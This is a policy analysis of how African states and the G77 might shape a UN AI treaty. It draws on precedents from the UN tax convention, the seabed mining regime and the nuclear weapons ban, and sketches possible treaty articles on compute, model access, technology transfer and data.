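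In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) see the April meeting as the start of a more sober approach, after an enthusiastic first discussion in 2024. They warn that different parts of the AU may develop conflicting policies, which is plausible because AI work is already divided among several bodies. The Commission's infrastructure department led work on the strategy, while the Peace and Security Council is waiting for a common position. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, is the AU's "champion" for AI. The Africa AI Council endorsed in Kigali comes under Smart Africa's steering committee, which the AU Commission co-chairs with a UN agency.

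The source-code demand is in tension with African trade law. The digital trade protocol that African leaders adopted in February 2024 generally stops member states from requiring source code from one another's companies as a condition of doing business. The protocol covers only trade within Africa, so the AU could still demand code from American or Chinese firms, but its negotiators would have to explain why those firms should be treated differently from African ones.

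### Two African treaties at very different speeds

The AU already has a relevant treaty, the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection, which includes a safeguard against legally significant decisions made by computers alone. Dersso and Habu suggest using the convention to strengthen AI governance. AU leaders adopted it in June 2014. It needed ratification by only 15 of the AU's 55 members, but that took until 2023. In those nine years, social media and cloud computing changed greatly, and ChatGPT was released.

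The African Continental Free Trade Area agreement was ratified much faster. Forty-four states signed it in Kigali in March 2018, and it had the 22 ratifications it needed about thirteen months later. Heads of state cared about it, and Niger's president, Mahamadou Issoufou, lobbied the others as its champion. The Malabo Convention had no such sponsor, and it also required governments to write cybercrime and data protection laws and set up an authority to enforce them.

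African states could ratify an AI treaty quickly, as they did the free trade agreement, or slowly, as they did the Malabo Convention. A fund and a training institution would give leaders visible gains to announce, as the trade deal did, whereas safety duties on companies would require new laws and regulators, as Malabo did. Abiy could champion an AI treaty as Issoufou championed the trade deal. But Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* (2026), an opinion article, warns that governments signed the trade agreement before they had the payment systems, procedures and regulators to make it work, and that the AU has a poor record of carrying out its own summit decisions. Even if an AI treaty entered into force quickly, states would still have to train inspectors.

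### Staff, chips and delegations

Africa has about 18 per cent of the world's people and less than 1 per cent of its GPU capacity, according to Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80*. Qubit Hub, which provides computing power in Nairobi, has an interest in stressing the shortage, but the figure is plausible. allAfrica reports that the continent supplies about 4 per cent of the global AI workforce. Okolo and Raji cite UN figures that 37 per cent of Africans use the internet, compared with 67 per cent of people worldwide. African governments want a treaty article on access because they are short of chips, but their shortage of specialists is a bigger obstacle to writing one.

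According to the African Union strategy, most AI meetings take place in rich cities that are expensive to reach, and African officials often do not hear about them in time or cannot follow the technical discussion. Many African experts do attend, but they have moved abroad. In April 2026 the Group of 77 asked for travel support so that developing countries could take part in the Geneva Dialogue.

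There seems to be no public count of African delegates at that meeting, and headcounts can mislead anyway. Nigeria registered about 1,400 people for the 2023 climate summit in Dubai, as many as China, but most of them were not negotiators. Negotiating capacity depends on how many people can spend three years following the same treaty article, and for AI that number is probably very small.

In April 2026, the communications minister of South Africa, the continent's largest economy, withdrew a draft national AI policy after journalists found fictitious academic references in it. The minister, Solly Malatsi, thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. Opponents of an African treaty text would certainly bring this up, although one bad draft does not show that South Africa lacks good lawyers, and the country co-wrote the Covid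 waiver.

Kenya and Nigeria provide better evidence. Schwab and colleagues compared twenty jurisdictions and found that these two were drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers. Okolo and Raji were less impressed by an earlier Nigerian bill, which did not separate levels of risk and lacked technical specifications. Both governments seem to be learning quickly, but they have not yet turned this into influence abroad. According to iAfrica (2026), a report by the Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan policy organisation, identifies the same problem across the continent.

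Foreign money has also helped produce the continent's AI texts. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) acknowledges technical and financial support from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. The Gates Foundation supported the Kigali declaration, according to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025). The AU has also agreed to a partnership with Google to train public officials in AI. TechTrendsKE's *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates* questions this partnership because those officials write procurement rules and digital strategies.

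This doesn't prove that donors chose the wording, and Google is unlikely to have asked for source-code disclosure. But the AU consistently rejects imported ethics in its documents, as the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) observes, and its position would be more convincing if African governments paid for more of the work.

### Spread between the powers

African governments have made different choices about whose AI projects to join.

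| Text or body | Main sponsor | African participants |
|---|---|---|
| Kigali declaration, 2025 | Rwanda | 52 states |
| AI summit declaration, 2026 | India | 12 states, including Egypt and Ethiopia |
| WAICO, 2026 | China | 13 states by the end of July |
| International network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | United States | Kenya |
| Council of Europe's AI treaty, 2024 | European states | None in the negotiations |

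African states have joined projects led by different powers, but fewer have done so than it appears. More than half are in neither the Indian nor the Chinese projects, even assuming that no country joined both. American-led groups seem to have attracted even fewer African governments. The AU also has its own tie to a fourth power, Europe, because African and European ministers committed in May 2025 to align their approaches to AI governance, according to ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*.

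Great-power pressure has split the African Group before. When the General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in March 2022, 28 African states voted in favour, 17 abstained, eight did not vote and Eritrea voted against. A vote on chip exports could also divide the group, because a government negotiating for an American data centre and one that has just signed up to WAICO would face opposite pressures.

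African states could probably hold a common position on funding and training, because the United States and China have both backed capacity-building at the UN and asking for it would offend neither. Their position would be weaker on technical standards, where WAICO members may already use Chinese-backed ones, and on rules that compel companies to share technology. Coups also complicate a common position. The AU has suspended several members after military takeovers, including Mali, Niger and Sudan. Suspended states can still vote at the UN, but they have no say in the AU position they are expected to support there.

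### Could the African Group write the draft?

Supporters of an African draft can point to the AU's unity on Security Council reform. In 2005 the AU demanded two permanent seats with a veto, and its members still defend that demand together, with a discipline that few other groups of this size have matched.

The same case also shows how hard a joint AU position is to change. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan needed African votes for their own plan to enlarge the council and offered a compromise without an immediate veto. AU leaders refused to change their position, both plans failed, and Africa still has no permanent seat. African diplomats drafting a treaty could not make concessions every week if 55 governments had to approve each one. In climate talks, African governments have partly solved this problem with a standing team, the African Group of Negotiators, whose chair serves for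 two years and whose lead negotiators each follow one subject. They could set up a similar team for AI.

Money should be less of an obstacle to treaty drafting than to the Africa AI Fund, which needs billions. A team of ten lawyers and engineers, at $200,000 each per year including travel, would cost $6 million over three years, or about $110,000 for each African state in the UN. The $200 million fund that the Lawyers Hub has proposed for AI governance capacity would cover this many times over. It would be harder to find ten people who understand both treaties and frontier models, and to keep them from taking jobs in London or San Francisco.

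On balance, the African Group looks like the strongest candidate to win a mandate, and it could plausibly write articles on finance and capacity. Neither it nor India could yet write frontier-risk provisions without outside experts. The AU's heads of state next meet in February 2027, three months before the second Global Dialogue, and could adopt a common position on AI then if the Commission finishes the draft in time.

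## When developing countries led treaty drafting before, what happened?

In 2023 the African Group persuaded the UN General Assembly to start work on a tax convention, despite opposition from the richest states. Governments were negotiating the text in Nairobi in early December 2026. Developing countries had earlier written much of the 1982 regime for deep-seabed mining and shared the lead with a few European states on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

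In each case developing countries got the talks they wanted, and in the two finished cases they got a text close to what they had asked for. The United States joined neither treaty and has walked out of the tax talks. Most other industrial states accepted the seabed regime only after a second agreement, in 1994, removed most of its redistributive provisions. This record suggests that a G77 draft on AI is achievable, but the United States or China would probably join only if the articles on sharing technology were dropped.

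### The tax convention: winning the mandate

The rules for taxing multinational companies grew out of model treaties that the League of Nations produced in 1928 (Bajpai, 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). The OECD has done most of the updating for the past six decades. Developing countries complain that companies can earn money from their citizens but pay little tax there, either because they have no local office or because they move the profits elsewhere.

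In December 2022 Nigeria, on behalf of the African Group, proposed a cautious resolution that started discussions and mentioned a possible "framework or instrument", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025). A year later the group asked for a framework convention. Britain proposed an amendment to delete the word "convention", which would have made the framework non-binding. Nigeria replied that this would keep developing countries on the margins, and the amendment failed by 107 votes to 55.

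| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2023 | Assembly committee approves work on a convention | 125 | 48 | 9 |
| 22 December 2023 | General Assembly confirms this | 111 | 46 | 10 |
| 16 August 2024 | Drafting committee adopts the terms of reference | 110 | 8 | 44 |
| 24 December 2024 | General Assembly adopts them and opens negotiations | 119 | 9 | 43 |
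| 6 February 2025 | Negotiating committee votes on requiring consensus | 42 | 98 | 10 |

The opposition shrank from 48 states to 8 in nine months, mainly because European Union members switched from voting against to abstaining. They had lost the argument over whether to negotiate and probably wanted some influence over the text. China, India and Russia voted in favour.

An Egyptian official, Ramy Youssef, chaired the committee that drafted the terms of reference for the UN tax convention. The terms cover the fair division of taxing rights between countries, tax evasion by very rich people, and capacity-building. They also provide for two early protocols, which each party to the convention can choose whether to join. Britain, Canada and the European Union proposed five last-minute amendments, and each lost by more than fifty votes, according to the UN General Assembly's *Promotion of inclusive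 and effective international tax cooperation at the United Nations* (2024). The G77 was not quite united, since Singapore voted for all five.

### The tax convention: the walkout and the text

Youssef then chaired the negotiations themselves, which opened in New York on 3 February 2025. On the first day, the American representative called the convention's goals "unwelcome overreach" and said that the United States would reject and oppose the outcome (Shrier, 2025, *Statement at the Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee*). The American delegates then left the room.

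The others spent most of that week on the voting rule. European states wanted consensus, and many African states wanted a simple majority. The committee agreed to exhaust every effort at consensus first. If that fails, it can adopt a protocol by two-thirds of those voting. The convention itself falls under the Assembly's ordinary rules, which require only a simple majority. The 98 states that voted down the consensus rule cast 70 per cent of the votes, so with the same turnout they could narrowly adopt a protocol on their own.

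Developing countries were more accommodating on substance. When the committee chose a subject for the second protocol, Brazil wanted to tax the very rich, and several others wanted to tackle illicit financial flows. The committee chose the prevention and resolution of tax disputes, which one delegation described as the "least controversial" option. Brazil had pointed out that this would not help governments raise revenue. The developing countries had the votes to insist on a more redistributive subject but did not do so. The United States left that same week.

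The UN released the first complete drafts in July 2026, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports that African and European delegates had submitted alternative drafts on cross-border services, but neither had enough support, so the officials leading that work wrote their own. Winning the mandate had therefore not given the African Group full control of the text. When delegates reviewed the drafts in August, OECD countries wanted the convention to recognise existing agreements on exchanging tax information. African countries refused because many of them had no part in writing those agreements. Some European delegates, worried about being outvoted, asked to be able to choose which provisions would apply to them.

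Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) called the August session an important procedural gain for African negotiators but not a substantive breakthrough. A revised draft followed on 16 November and left several of the most important questions open, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. In Nairobi, the African Group proposed that parties should "adopt" measures against harmful tax practices, rather than only "explore" them as the draft said. Mexico, Switzerland and three EU members opposed the change, according to *UN tax convention* (2025), a regularly updated page by the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group. Three sessions remain in 2027 before the text is due at the General Assembly.

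Switzerland warned in 2023 that rules made by majority "will not be implemented on a large scale", according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions*. The American walkout seems to support this, but consensus did not keep the United States in either. In 2023 the American delegate opposed the UN talks because they might undermine a tax deal that 141 jurisdictions had supported through the OECD. In January 2025 President Trump disowned that deal too. Five months later, after Congress threatened to tax investors from their countries, the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies from the main parts of the deal's minimum tax. Evidently a powerful state can also get concessions from outside a consensus agreement.

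### The seabed: common heritage

In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the ocean floor beyond national waters should be the "common heritage of mankind". Mining companies were interested in manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie several kilometres down and contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Only a few industrial countries had the technology to collect them, and developing countries feared that these few would take the best sites. The General Assembly adopted Pardo's principle in 1970 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The United States could easily vote for it because states had not yet decided what the principle required.

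The conference that had to decide met from 1973 to 1982. A Cameroonian, Paul Engo, chaired its committee on the seabed, and the G77 got much of what it wanted into the text:

- A company applying for a mining site had to propose an area large enough for two mines. A new International Seabed Authority would reserve one half for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise.
- The company had to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. Developing countries mining a reserved site could claim the same right.
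- Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half of it through interest-free loans.
- The Authority would limit production, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.
- Mining companies would pay the Authority, which would share the proceeds among states, with particular regard to developing countries.

Some of this began as an American offer. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, proposed to help the Enterprise with money and technology if private companies got secure access to the other sites. But the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, objected to the forced sale of private technology, the limits on production, and a procedure that could eventually impose amendments on the United States without the Senate's consent.

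The United States asked for a vote on the whole convention on 30 April 1982 and lost by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela also voted against, while Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. France and Japan voted in favour but did not ratify. The main industrial countries passed their own seabed mining laws and agreed among themselves not to license overlapping claims.

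### The seabed: the 1994 agreement

By the early 1990s the convention was approaching the sixty ratifications it needed, nearly all from developing countries. They would soon have a Seabed Authority without the countries that had the mining companies and would have paid most of its bills. The UN Secretary-General had begun informal consultations in 1990 to find out what would persuade the industrial states to join. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted the resulting agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions, less than four months before the convention entered into force.

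The 1994 agreement officially implements the seabed part of the convention, but it prevails where the two conflict, which they often do. It cancelled the compulsory sale of technology, so the Enterprise and developing countries would have to obtain it on the open market or through joint ventures. It also ended the limits on production and the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. It gave groups of industrial states the power to block decisions in the Authority's council and reserved a council seat for the United States. The agreement kept the common heritage principle, the reserved sites and the promise to share revenue.

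This brought in most of the holdouts. Germany joined in 1994, France and Japan in 1996 and Britain in 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it or on the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries held exploration contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, applied within days through an American subsidiary. Developing countries had given up the technology clause thirty years earlier largely to satisfy the United States, which was now bypassing the remaining international rules on seabed mining.

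Pressure from powerful states only partly explains the change. Metal prices had fallen and the expected start of commercial mining had slipped by decades, so the clauses were worth little by 1994. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and many developing countries had themselves lost faith in state-run enterprises. The G77 might have held out longer if it had expected large revenues soon.

### The nuclear ban: a treaty without its targets

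The campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons initially focused on their effects on people, the subject of conferences hosted by Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014. Austria and Ireland then joined Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa in proposing a mandate to negotiate the treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2016 by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. The talks followed the Assembly's rules, so no state had a veto.

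Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican diplomat, chaired the conference that negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and she wrote the first draft. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all the allies that the United States protects with its nuclear weapons stayed away. With no powerful opponents to satisfy, the conference finished in about four weeks of meetings. It adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member present, voted against, and Singapore abstained.

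The nuclear weapons ban treaty needed ratification by any fifty states to enter into force, whereas the 1996 test-ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named states. The ban treaty entered into force in January 2021. By September 2026 it had 75 parties and another 25 signatories, according to Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. NATO's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia have not joined either, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026).

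The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with South Africa in the chair. They agreed to create an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons and tests but put off setting up a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The treaty makes any party that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for helping the countries it affected. The states that did almost all the testing are not parties, so people in Kazakhstan and Kiribati have a right to assistance, but the treaty does not oblige the most obvious payers to fund it.

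### What a majority can and cannot do

If the mandate permits voting, a majority can carry a treaty from the first resolution to the adopted text, because each UN member has one vote. But the majority can't make any government ratify it. Each government decides by comparing what it would give up by joining with what it would lose by staying out. The United States had little to lose by staying out of the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982, because its navy could already sail where it wanted and its companies could mine the seabed under American law.

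The drafters can then accept a treaty without the holdouts, as the supporters of the nuclear ban did, or make concessions to get them to join. These concessions usually weaken or remove the articles on redistribution, because those take the most from the holdouts. Most of the other articles in the law of the sea, such as those on shipping lanes and fishing zones, also benefited the industrial states, so removing them would not have persuaded any holdouts to join. Negotiators made similar concessions on the Covid waiver proposed by India and South Africa, cutting trade secrets, tests and treatments.

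The evidence for this last step is thinner than for the rest and comes mainly from the seabed and vaccine waiver cases. The ban treaty's supporters never made such an offer, and the tax talks are unfinished. Redistribution is the main subject of those talks, so the African Group cannot concede all of it without defeating the convention's purpose. The group is more likely to accept optional rules, which let a rich country join the convention but skip the articles that would cost it revenue.

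### Can a treaty work without the powerful?

Defenders of majority-made treaties reply that a treaty can matter even if the great powers don't ratify it. It can change what governments and investors consider acceptable and strengthen its supporters' position in the next negotiation. In ICIJ's *Trump pulled the U.S. out of global tax agreements and negotiations* (2025), tax campaigner Tove Maria Ryding said that most countries, including the European ones, had stayed in the tax talks after the US walkout, and that the United States often ends up "playing catch up".

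The tax convention has the best chance of proving this right, because its parties control something valuable. A government can tax payments that leave its territory, whether or not the recipient's government approves. If eighty countries taxed digital services in the same way, American companies would face the new rules in each of them. But the United States can retaliate. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and a poorer country would find it harder to resist such pressure. Existing tax treaties with the United States would also still bind the countries that have them.

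The seabed regime gave developing countries bargaining power. The industrial states reopened talks in the 1990s partly because the convention was about to enter into force without them. They accepted the Authority and the common heritage principle, neither of which would exist if the G77 had waited for American approval. The United States has treated most of the convention outside the seabed rules as customary law since 1983. In 2023 governments wrote the common heritage principle into a treaty on marine life in the high seas. But no company had begun commercial mining by the end of 2025, so developing countries had received no share of profits.

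The nuclear ban has mostly changed the behaviour of states and institutions that had little to do with nuclear weapons policy. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, announced in 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, and some other investors did the same. Any effect on nuclear arsenals is hard to find. The last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, and the ban's parties expressed alarm at growing reliance on nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Supporters can answer that norms take decades to have an effect. That may be true, but it makes the claim almost impossible to test after five years.

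These cases suggest that a treaty without powerful states works best when its parties control something that those states or their companies need. Tax authorities control access to their markets. Those who held legal title to the seabed had some control because banks and mining companies dislike disputed claims. The parties to the nuclear ban had almost nothing that Russia or the United States needed to keep their weapons.

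### What the pattern means for AI

The first part of the pattern should hold for AI. A coalition of the African Group, most of the rest of the G77 and a few sympathetic European states could probably open treaty talks over American objections. The coalition would be wise to follow the African Group's approach on tax, starting with a mild resolution and introducing the word "convention" a year later. It should also settle the voting rule early, because opponents who lose the vote on the mandate will try to regain a veto through that rule.

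Frontier-risk provisions would then have the nuclear problem, because they would bind almost no frontier developer unless the United States or China joined. A hundred other states could ratify a duty to test the most capable models without any of them hosting a company that had to run the tests. Those states could still bar untested models from their markets, which would put some pressure on companies but would not stop an American laboratory from training a dangerous model or using it internally.

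Compulsory access would look more like the seabed regime, because a duty on AI companies to share trained parameters or sell chips on fair terms closely resembles the duty to sell mining technology to the Enterprise. The United States would probably refuse such a treaty, and the treaty's supporters would later face the choice the G77 faced in 1990. They might drop the duty to gain American membership, and the Senate might still decline to ratify, so any concession should depend on ratification rather than signature.

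Rules on what AI companies earn and do inside the parties' own markets have better prospects, as in the tax case. The draft protocol on cross-border services already has an article on automated digital services, which would probably cover many AI subscriptions. A 10 per cent tax on a Kenyan customer's $20 monthly subscription would raise $2 a month for Kenya's treasury. This is a modest form of benefit-sharing, but Kenya would not need US agreement to collect it. If the tax convention succeeds, it may give developing countries a share of the gains from AI before anyone starts drafting an AI treaty.

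### Where the comparison fails

In the older cases, the powers that stayed out mostly agreed with each other. The industrial states coordinated their seabed claims, and all nine nuclear-armed states rejected the ban. The two AI powers are rivals, and China has courted developing countries with proposals on capacity-building and voted for the tax convention's terms. A G77 text on capacity-building might therefore win the support of one of the two from the start, which neither of the finished treaties managed at adoption. But the rivalry makes limits on frontier AI harder to agree on, since neither country is likely to accept limits that don't bind the other.

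AI companies also need developing countries more than seabed miners or nuclear-armed states did. The companies want users in India, Nigeria and Brazil, and often want their data and languages too. This gives a large group of countries some bargaining power if they act together. A small country that set conditions alone would risk losing the service, and its citizens might well blame their own government.

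An AI model is also easy to copy, unlike a mining ship. Chinese companies already publish capable open-weight models, so a university in Accra can use one without a treaty requiring technology transfer. The university still needs chips and electricity to run the model, and it depends on the developer continuing to publish. In a treaty, access to computing power may therefore matter more, and access to models less, than the old demand for technology transfer suggests.

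The seabed precedent probably differs most from AI in the value of what the parties would be giving up. The G77 abandoned its technology clause when seabed mining was decades away. AI already earns a great deal of money, which gives developing countries more reason to defend a sharing clause and the United States more reason to resist it. The decade-long stalemate over the seabed did little harm because the nodules remained unmined.

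The African Group's tax initiative will have taken about five years from its first resolution to a finished text if it meets its deadline. At that pace, an AI process that began at the UN's review in September 2027 would produce a text in 2032, and states would still have to ratify it. By then, companies would have replaced their models many times, and other countries might have developed frontier models. The seabed negotiators wrote a list of 1970s mining methods into their articles. A drafter who did the same with today's AI technologies would probably finish with rules for systems that nobody used anymore.

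Nuclear-armed states believe their weapons keep them safe, and the ban offered them nothing in return for giving those weapons up. With AI, the United States and China may come to fear accidents or misuse that they cannot prevent alone. They would then want other countries to restrict dangerous models and report incidents, and would need the G77's signatures to get a global rule. Developing countries could ask for access in exchange, as they have in some earlier bargains over dangerous technologies. Their position would be much stronger than in 1982, when the United States could get almost everything it wanted from them without the treaty.

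## What would access, capacity and benefit-sharing look like as treaty articles?

Drafters could turn each of these demands into a treaty article, but some of the articles would require little of anyone. Money is the easiest subject, because a government either pays its share or does not. Models and technology are harder, because private companies own most of them and a treaty binds only states. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asked for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes". To meet that standard, an article has to state who owes what to whom, in units that an outsider can check, and a promise of "equitable access" does not do this.

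No government seems to have published draft articles of this kind. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (January 2026) proposed six outcomes for the UN process, including an "AI Capacity and Access Framework" and a framework for evaluating frontier models. Drafters would still have to write the duties that the capacity and access framework would contain.

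### Inputs, models or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the options by what countries share, which can be the inputs to AI (computing power, data, skilled people and training methods), access to finished models, or the money AI earns. Inputs help local developers first and everyone else later, through what those developers build. Finished models help anyone with a phone and an internet connection. Money is the most flexible, since a government can spend it on chips or clean water.

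The right choice depends on the motive for sharing, and Dennis and colleagues identify three: economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitical advantage. Free credits for an American cloud service could help a Ghanaian start-up grow and win the United States some goodwill, but they would not make Ghana less dependent on American technology. Inputs also depend on one another. A university that receives a thousand chips but has nobody to program them would gain little from them.

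Some benefits of AI may spread without a treaty. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes resources that spread passively through markets from those that governments or companies share deliberately. Prices for AI have fallen quickly, and free models are available in most countries. But in early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, which Dennis and colleagues put at 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Markets will probably bring cheap chatbots to most of the world, but they are much less likely to bring computing power to Chad or good speech recognition to a language with 200,000 speakers. A treaty could add most where markets are unlikely to provide such resources.

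### Computing power

An article on computing power might read: "Each Party listed in Annex A shall provide the Facility each year with the agreed number of computing hours, free of charge." Annex A would list the states with large data centres. Researchers, start-ups and ministries in eligible countries would apply to the Facility for hours. Drafters would have to define a computing hour by machine performance, because Annex A states could otherwise meet their quota with their oldest machines.

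The Facility could start by using existing computing capacity instead of building its own. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends drawing on public computing schemes like those of the United States, the European Union and Japan, with an explicit mandate to serve developing countries. It also recommends published eligibility rules, independent review and priority for uses in the public interest. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two networks of campaign groups from developing countries, want something more permanent. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports their call for "a global facility for public compute", which would be a network of research centres with a central hub.

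The main weakness of cloud access is that the provider can cut it off. Dennis and colleagues count the provider's ability to adjust or withdraw access as an advantage, but they also warn that powerful states could use benefit-sharing for coercion. A treaty could require a year's notice before any withdrawal. It could also require that users be able to move their work to another provider, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* recommends. Chips that a country hosts itself are harder to take away, but they need steady electricity and become outdated within a few years. Neither arrangement helps people who are offline, and only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have internet access, according to figures that Okolo and Raji cite.

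### Access to models

A treaty can oblige the United States and China to make companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba sell to Bolivia, though it cannot directly oblige the companies themselves. An article might read: "Each Party shall ensure that developers in its jurisdiction offer their models in all other Parties on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms." The phrase "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" comes from patent licensing, where owners of patents on mobile phone standards make the same promise. Companies have spent years in court over what "fair" means, so a treaty would need more exact wording.

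One measure of access is price relative to income. A standard $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, more than a fifth of average annual income in a low-income country. A company that charged $20 everywhere would satisfy a ban on discrimination but price out most people in such a country. The article could cap the price at a share of average income, but customers in rich countries would disguise their location to get the discount. Companies may also offer lower prices voluntarily. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a plan in India for less than $5 a month.

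Drafters would also have to specify the kind of access. A chatbot is enough for a pupil, while a software company needs the programming interface and a researcher may need the trained parameters. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that developers may refuse deeper access to stop others from imitating their models. For models that states build together, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that licensed bodies could offer access within their own countries or adapt the models to local uses.

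Governments that buy foreign AI models might also want the right to shut them off. At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said a government should be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Such a right would be easy to add to an access article and would help small states that have no other leverage over the supplier.

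An article on open-weight models would be the easiest to verify. A treaty could require developers to publish a model's parameters, say, two years after its commercial release, under a licence that allows anyone to modify and sell it. An inspector would only have to download the file and read the licence. Home governments would impose the duty on developers, and everyone would benefit, including rivals in rich countries. But users would still need computing power, and nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

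The South Centre asks only that governments "promote" open-source AI, which would oblige them to do almost nothing. A compromise would require open-source release only for models built with public money. That requirement would also cover India's subsidised developers.

### Technology transfer

The South Centre wants governments to mandate the transfer of AI technology and pair it with training. The strictest version would force companies to sell their technology, as the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required of seabed miners. A 1994 agreement dropped that requirement, and a similar one for AI would probably be dropped too.

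Trade law already has a milder version. Since 1995, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property has required developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. The duty is binding, with the word "shall" in its text, and countries must report on it annually. But it sets no quantity, and researchers found that many of the reported programmes had little to do with technology transfer or with the poorest countries. An AI article that copied this wording would let a government count a short seminar towards its obligation.

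Export controls are another obstacle, because a state cannot easily promise to transfer a technology that it forbids its companies to export. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), produced by a largely Chinese group of experts, argues that such controls increasingly limit international cooperation. A treaty could require governments to approve exports for civilian use unless they gave specific reasons for refusal. The United States would object on security grounds, and refusals with vague reasons would be hard to challenge.

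Skilled people may be the most practical form of transfer, since much AI knowledge is in engineers' heads. A treaty could require rich countries to fund a fixed number of research posts each year, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency provides training and technical projects for its members. The number of trainees working in their own region five years later would be a better measure of success than the number trained. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. The money would therefore have to cover jobs as well as courses.

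### Payment for data and languages

Developing countries supply some of the text, speech and images that companies use to train models. The South Centre wants the law to treat training data as a "sovereign resource", so that countries can benefit from its use and control how companies mine it. Companies would owe the payment, but it is less clear who would receive it. Hausa, for example, has tens of millions of speakers in Nigeria and Niger and many more elsewhere, so several governments could claim payment for the same language data. The campaign groups that Lean describes want communities to have rights over their shared data, which could conflict with a government's claim to own it.

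The obvious precedent is the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* roughly describes as a "payment for genetic resources" deal. A company that wants to study a plant from Peru must get Peru's permission and agree on terms, which often include a share of any profit. This works badly once the plant's genetic sequence is in an open database, because the company no longer needs the plant. In 2024 governments agreed that large companies using such sequences should pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue into a common fund. Payment is voluntary, and the fund received very little in its first months.

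Text on the web raises the same problem on a larger scale. Some training sets contain 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and nobody can reliably trace a model's earnings to particular pages. Paying by volume would also do little for small languages. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue paid 1 per cent of it for training data, a language that supplied 0.01 per cent of the text would receive $50,000 a year.

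A data trust could work better for data that companies do not already have. In the arrangement Dennis and colleagues describe, a public body licenses data to developers and receives a percentage of the revenue from the resulting models. A trust holding 10,000 hours of well-labelled Hausa speech would have something worth licensing, as long as the data did not leak.

For most small languages, though, a duty to provide a good service would probably be worth more than a payment. A treaty could require developers to test their main models in a list of languages and publish the results. The New Delhi commitments by AI companies are similar but let the companies choose the languages. A November 2026 brief from the UN's scientific panel stressed that tests in a country's own languages can show where AI systems "fall short or are unsafe", as allAfrica reports. A testing duty would cost little and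 also improve safety.

### The UN's proposed fund

The most developed funding proposal is in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which Secretary-General António Guterres sent to the General Assembly in July 2025. It proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Governments and philanthropic foundations would provide most of the money, and a committee of donors, UN bodies and recipient representatives would guide its use.

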